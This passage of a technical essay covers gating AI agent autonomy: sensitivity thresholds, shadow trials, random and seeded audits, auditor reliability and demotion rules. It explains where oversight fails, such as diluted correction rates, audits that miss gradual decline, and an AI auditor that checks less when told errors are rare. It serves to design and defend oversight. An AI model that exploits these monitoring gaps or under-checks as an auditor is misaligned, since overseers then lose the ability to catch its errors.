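The definition needs one change when an agent can only approve a case or pass it to a person. Such an agent approves every case it decides alone, so it misses every human stop among them, and its error rate on those stops is always 100%. The gate should instead limit missed stops as a share of all human stops, including those the agent passed on. This share equals one minus sensitivity.

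### The full procedure on the four agents

Before the trial, the organization fixes the unit of decision, the list of actions and R = 20. It also fixes the gate, which has three parts:

- the 95% interval for sensitivity must lie above 0.90;
- the needless-stop rate must be at most 10%;
- the cost must be lower than that of the best constant policy and of any simple rule the organization could run instead.

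The agents then run in shadow mode on 10,000 randomly chosen cases, and an adjudicator re-decides a sample of the agreements and disagreements. For simplicity, we assume that this check upholds the human decisions, that the cases are unrelated and that no simple rule does better than always-approve.

| Agent | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Needless-stop rate | Cost at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 0 (0 to 0.02) | 0% | 4,000 |
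| Random-stop | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.05) | 2.0% | 4,116 |
| Lenient | 0.40 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.4% | 2,440 |
| Cautious | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80) | 2.6% | 1,250 |
| Cautious, with people deciding flagged cases | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.97) | 8.3% | 1,010 |

The two trivial policies fail because their sensitivity is no higher than their needless-stop rate. The lenient and cautious agents both show skill and have a lower loss than the best constant policy, but neither catches enough stops to act alone on the whole stream. The cautious agent passes if people decide the flagged cases.

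If the organization chose the risk cut-off after seeing these results, it needs to test the combination on new cases. With another 200 human stops, the combination would pass if it missed no more than 11. If its true sensitivity is 0.95, it would pass about 70% of the time. The organization should also check each type of case separately, because 10 missed stops may be acceptable if spread across the stream but unacceptable if they all involve large payments. A named person then authorizes the agent to approve only unflagged cases.

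### Replacing the lost human decisions

Once the agent acts alone, people no longer decide the cases it approves, so the agreement table can't be updated. The correction rate can then fall just because people check fewer decisions. If always-approve were given autonomy and reviewers checked 3% of its 10,000 decisions, they would find about 6 of its 200 missed stops. Dividing those 6 corrections by all 10,000 decisions gives a correction rate of 0.06%, compared with 2% before it had autonomy. The rate should be calculated using only the decisions that someone checked.

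Random audits are the most direct replacement. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that sends each new case to a person with a probability that can depend on anything known beforehand. The estimates stay valid whenever the organization checks them. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to audit more cases from the groups that affect the final score most. This saves little when the groups are similar, and it assumes the expert's answer is correct.

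What the audits are meant to control matters as much as it did for the gate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims to keep the overall error rate below a limit with as few audits as possible. With a limit of 5%, an agent that always approves would need no audits.

Random audits detect a collapse well but a gradual decline poorly. Suppose people decide the cases that the cautious agent flags, and reviewers check 300 of its unreviewed approvals each month. The organization withdraws the agent's autonomy if the reviewers find three or more missed stops.

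- If the agent's sensitivity stays at 0.95, this happens by bad luck in about 0.5% of months.
- If the agent starts to approve everything, the audit detects it 94% of the time.
- If sensitivity falls to 0.75, the audit detects it only 23% of the time.

Seeded cases can fill this gap because the agent should stop every one of them. Suppose the organization plants 50 a month and acts when the agent misses seven or more. An agent with a sensitivity of 0.95 would reach that threshold about 1% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.75 about 98% of the time. But seeded cases only test for problems that somebody has thought of, so they can't replace random audits.

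The auditors' judgments need checking too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Reviewers can record on the audit form what evidence they looked at, as well as whether they think the decision was right.

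Using an AI as the auditor doesn't remove this problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. In one comparison, 30% of drafts had an error, but when the researchers told the model the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, while a single lookup caught about a third. An auditor told that the agent is nearly always right may therefore check too little to notice if the agent becomes less accurate.

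Some warning signs can be detected without human decisions. The cautious agent and its risk score together send about 100 of every 1,000 cases to people. If this fell to 50, either the agent or the stream of cases would have changed, and someone should find out which. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes: people have changed how they work, the agent has got worse, or the standard for judging it has shifted. They also advise tracking several aspects of quality separately. When they moved a small pilot to a new topic, a model judge's average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving clear next steps was 0.770.

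### Taking autonomy away

Proposals differ in how they promote agents, but most make demotion faster than promotion. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), a program cuts an agent's authority as soon as the agent's readiness score drops by more than a set amount. It restores authority only after several good readings in a row, and one reading that falls short restarts the count. The network system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* demotes its agent only for the type of incident where failures have become too common. That limits the disruption, but there are fewer failures to judge by within each type. The system also reviews an agent when people start to override it in a consistent pattern.

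A change of model should trigger a new test even if nothing has gone wrong. *Soei* gives a model upgrade as an example of a change that can push a measure past its limit and make the agent lose its autonomy level. Replaying old trial cases is a quick way to find serious faults in a new version. Passing them is weaker evidence that the version is good, because engineers may have tuned it on those cases.

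The organization should also decide in advance what replaces the agent. At R = 20, returning every case to a person produces a loss of 980 per 1,000 decisions, compared with 400 for approving everything. The last version that passed the gate is therefore usually a better fallback on this stream than full review, unless it has the same fault. Where a single missed stop could be catastrophic, R is much higher and full review is justified.

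Under Weber and Taneja's rule, a demoted agent has to meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorization. It can do so after returning to shadow mode.
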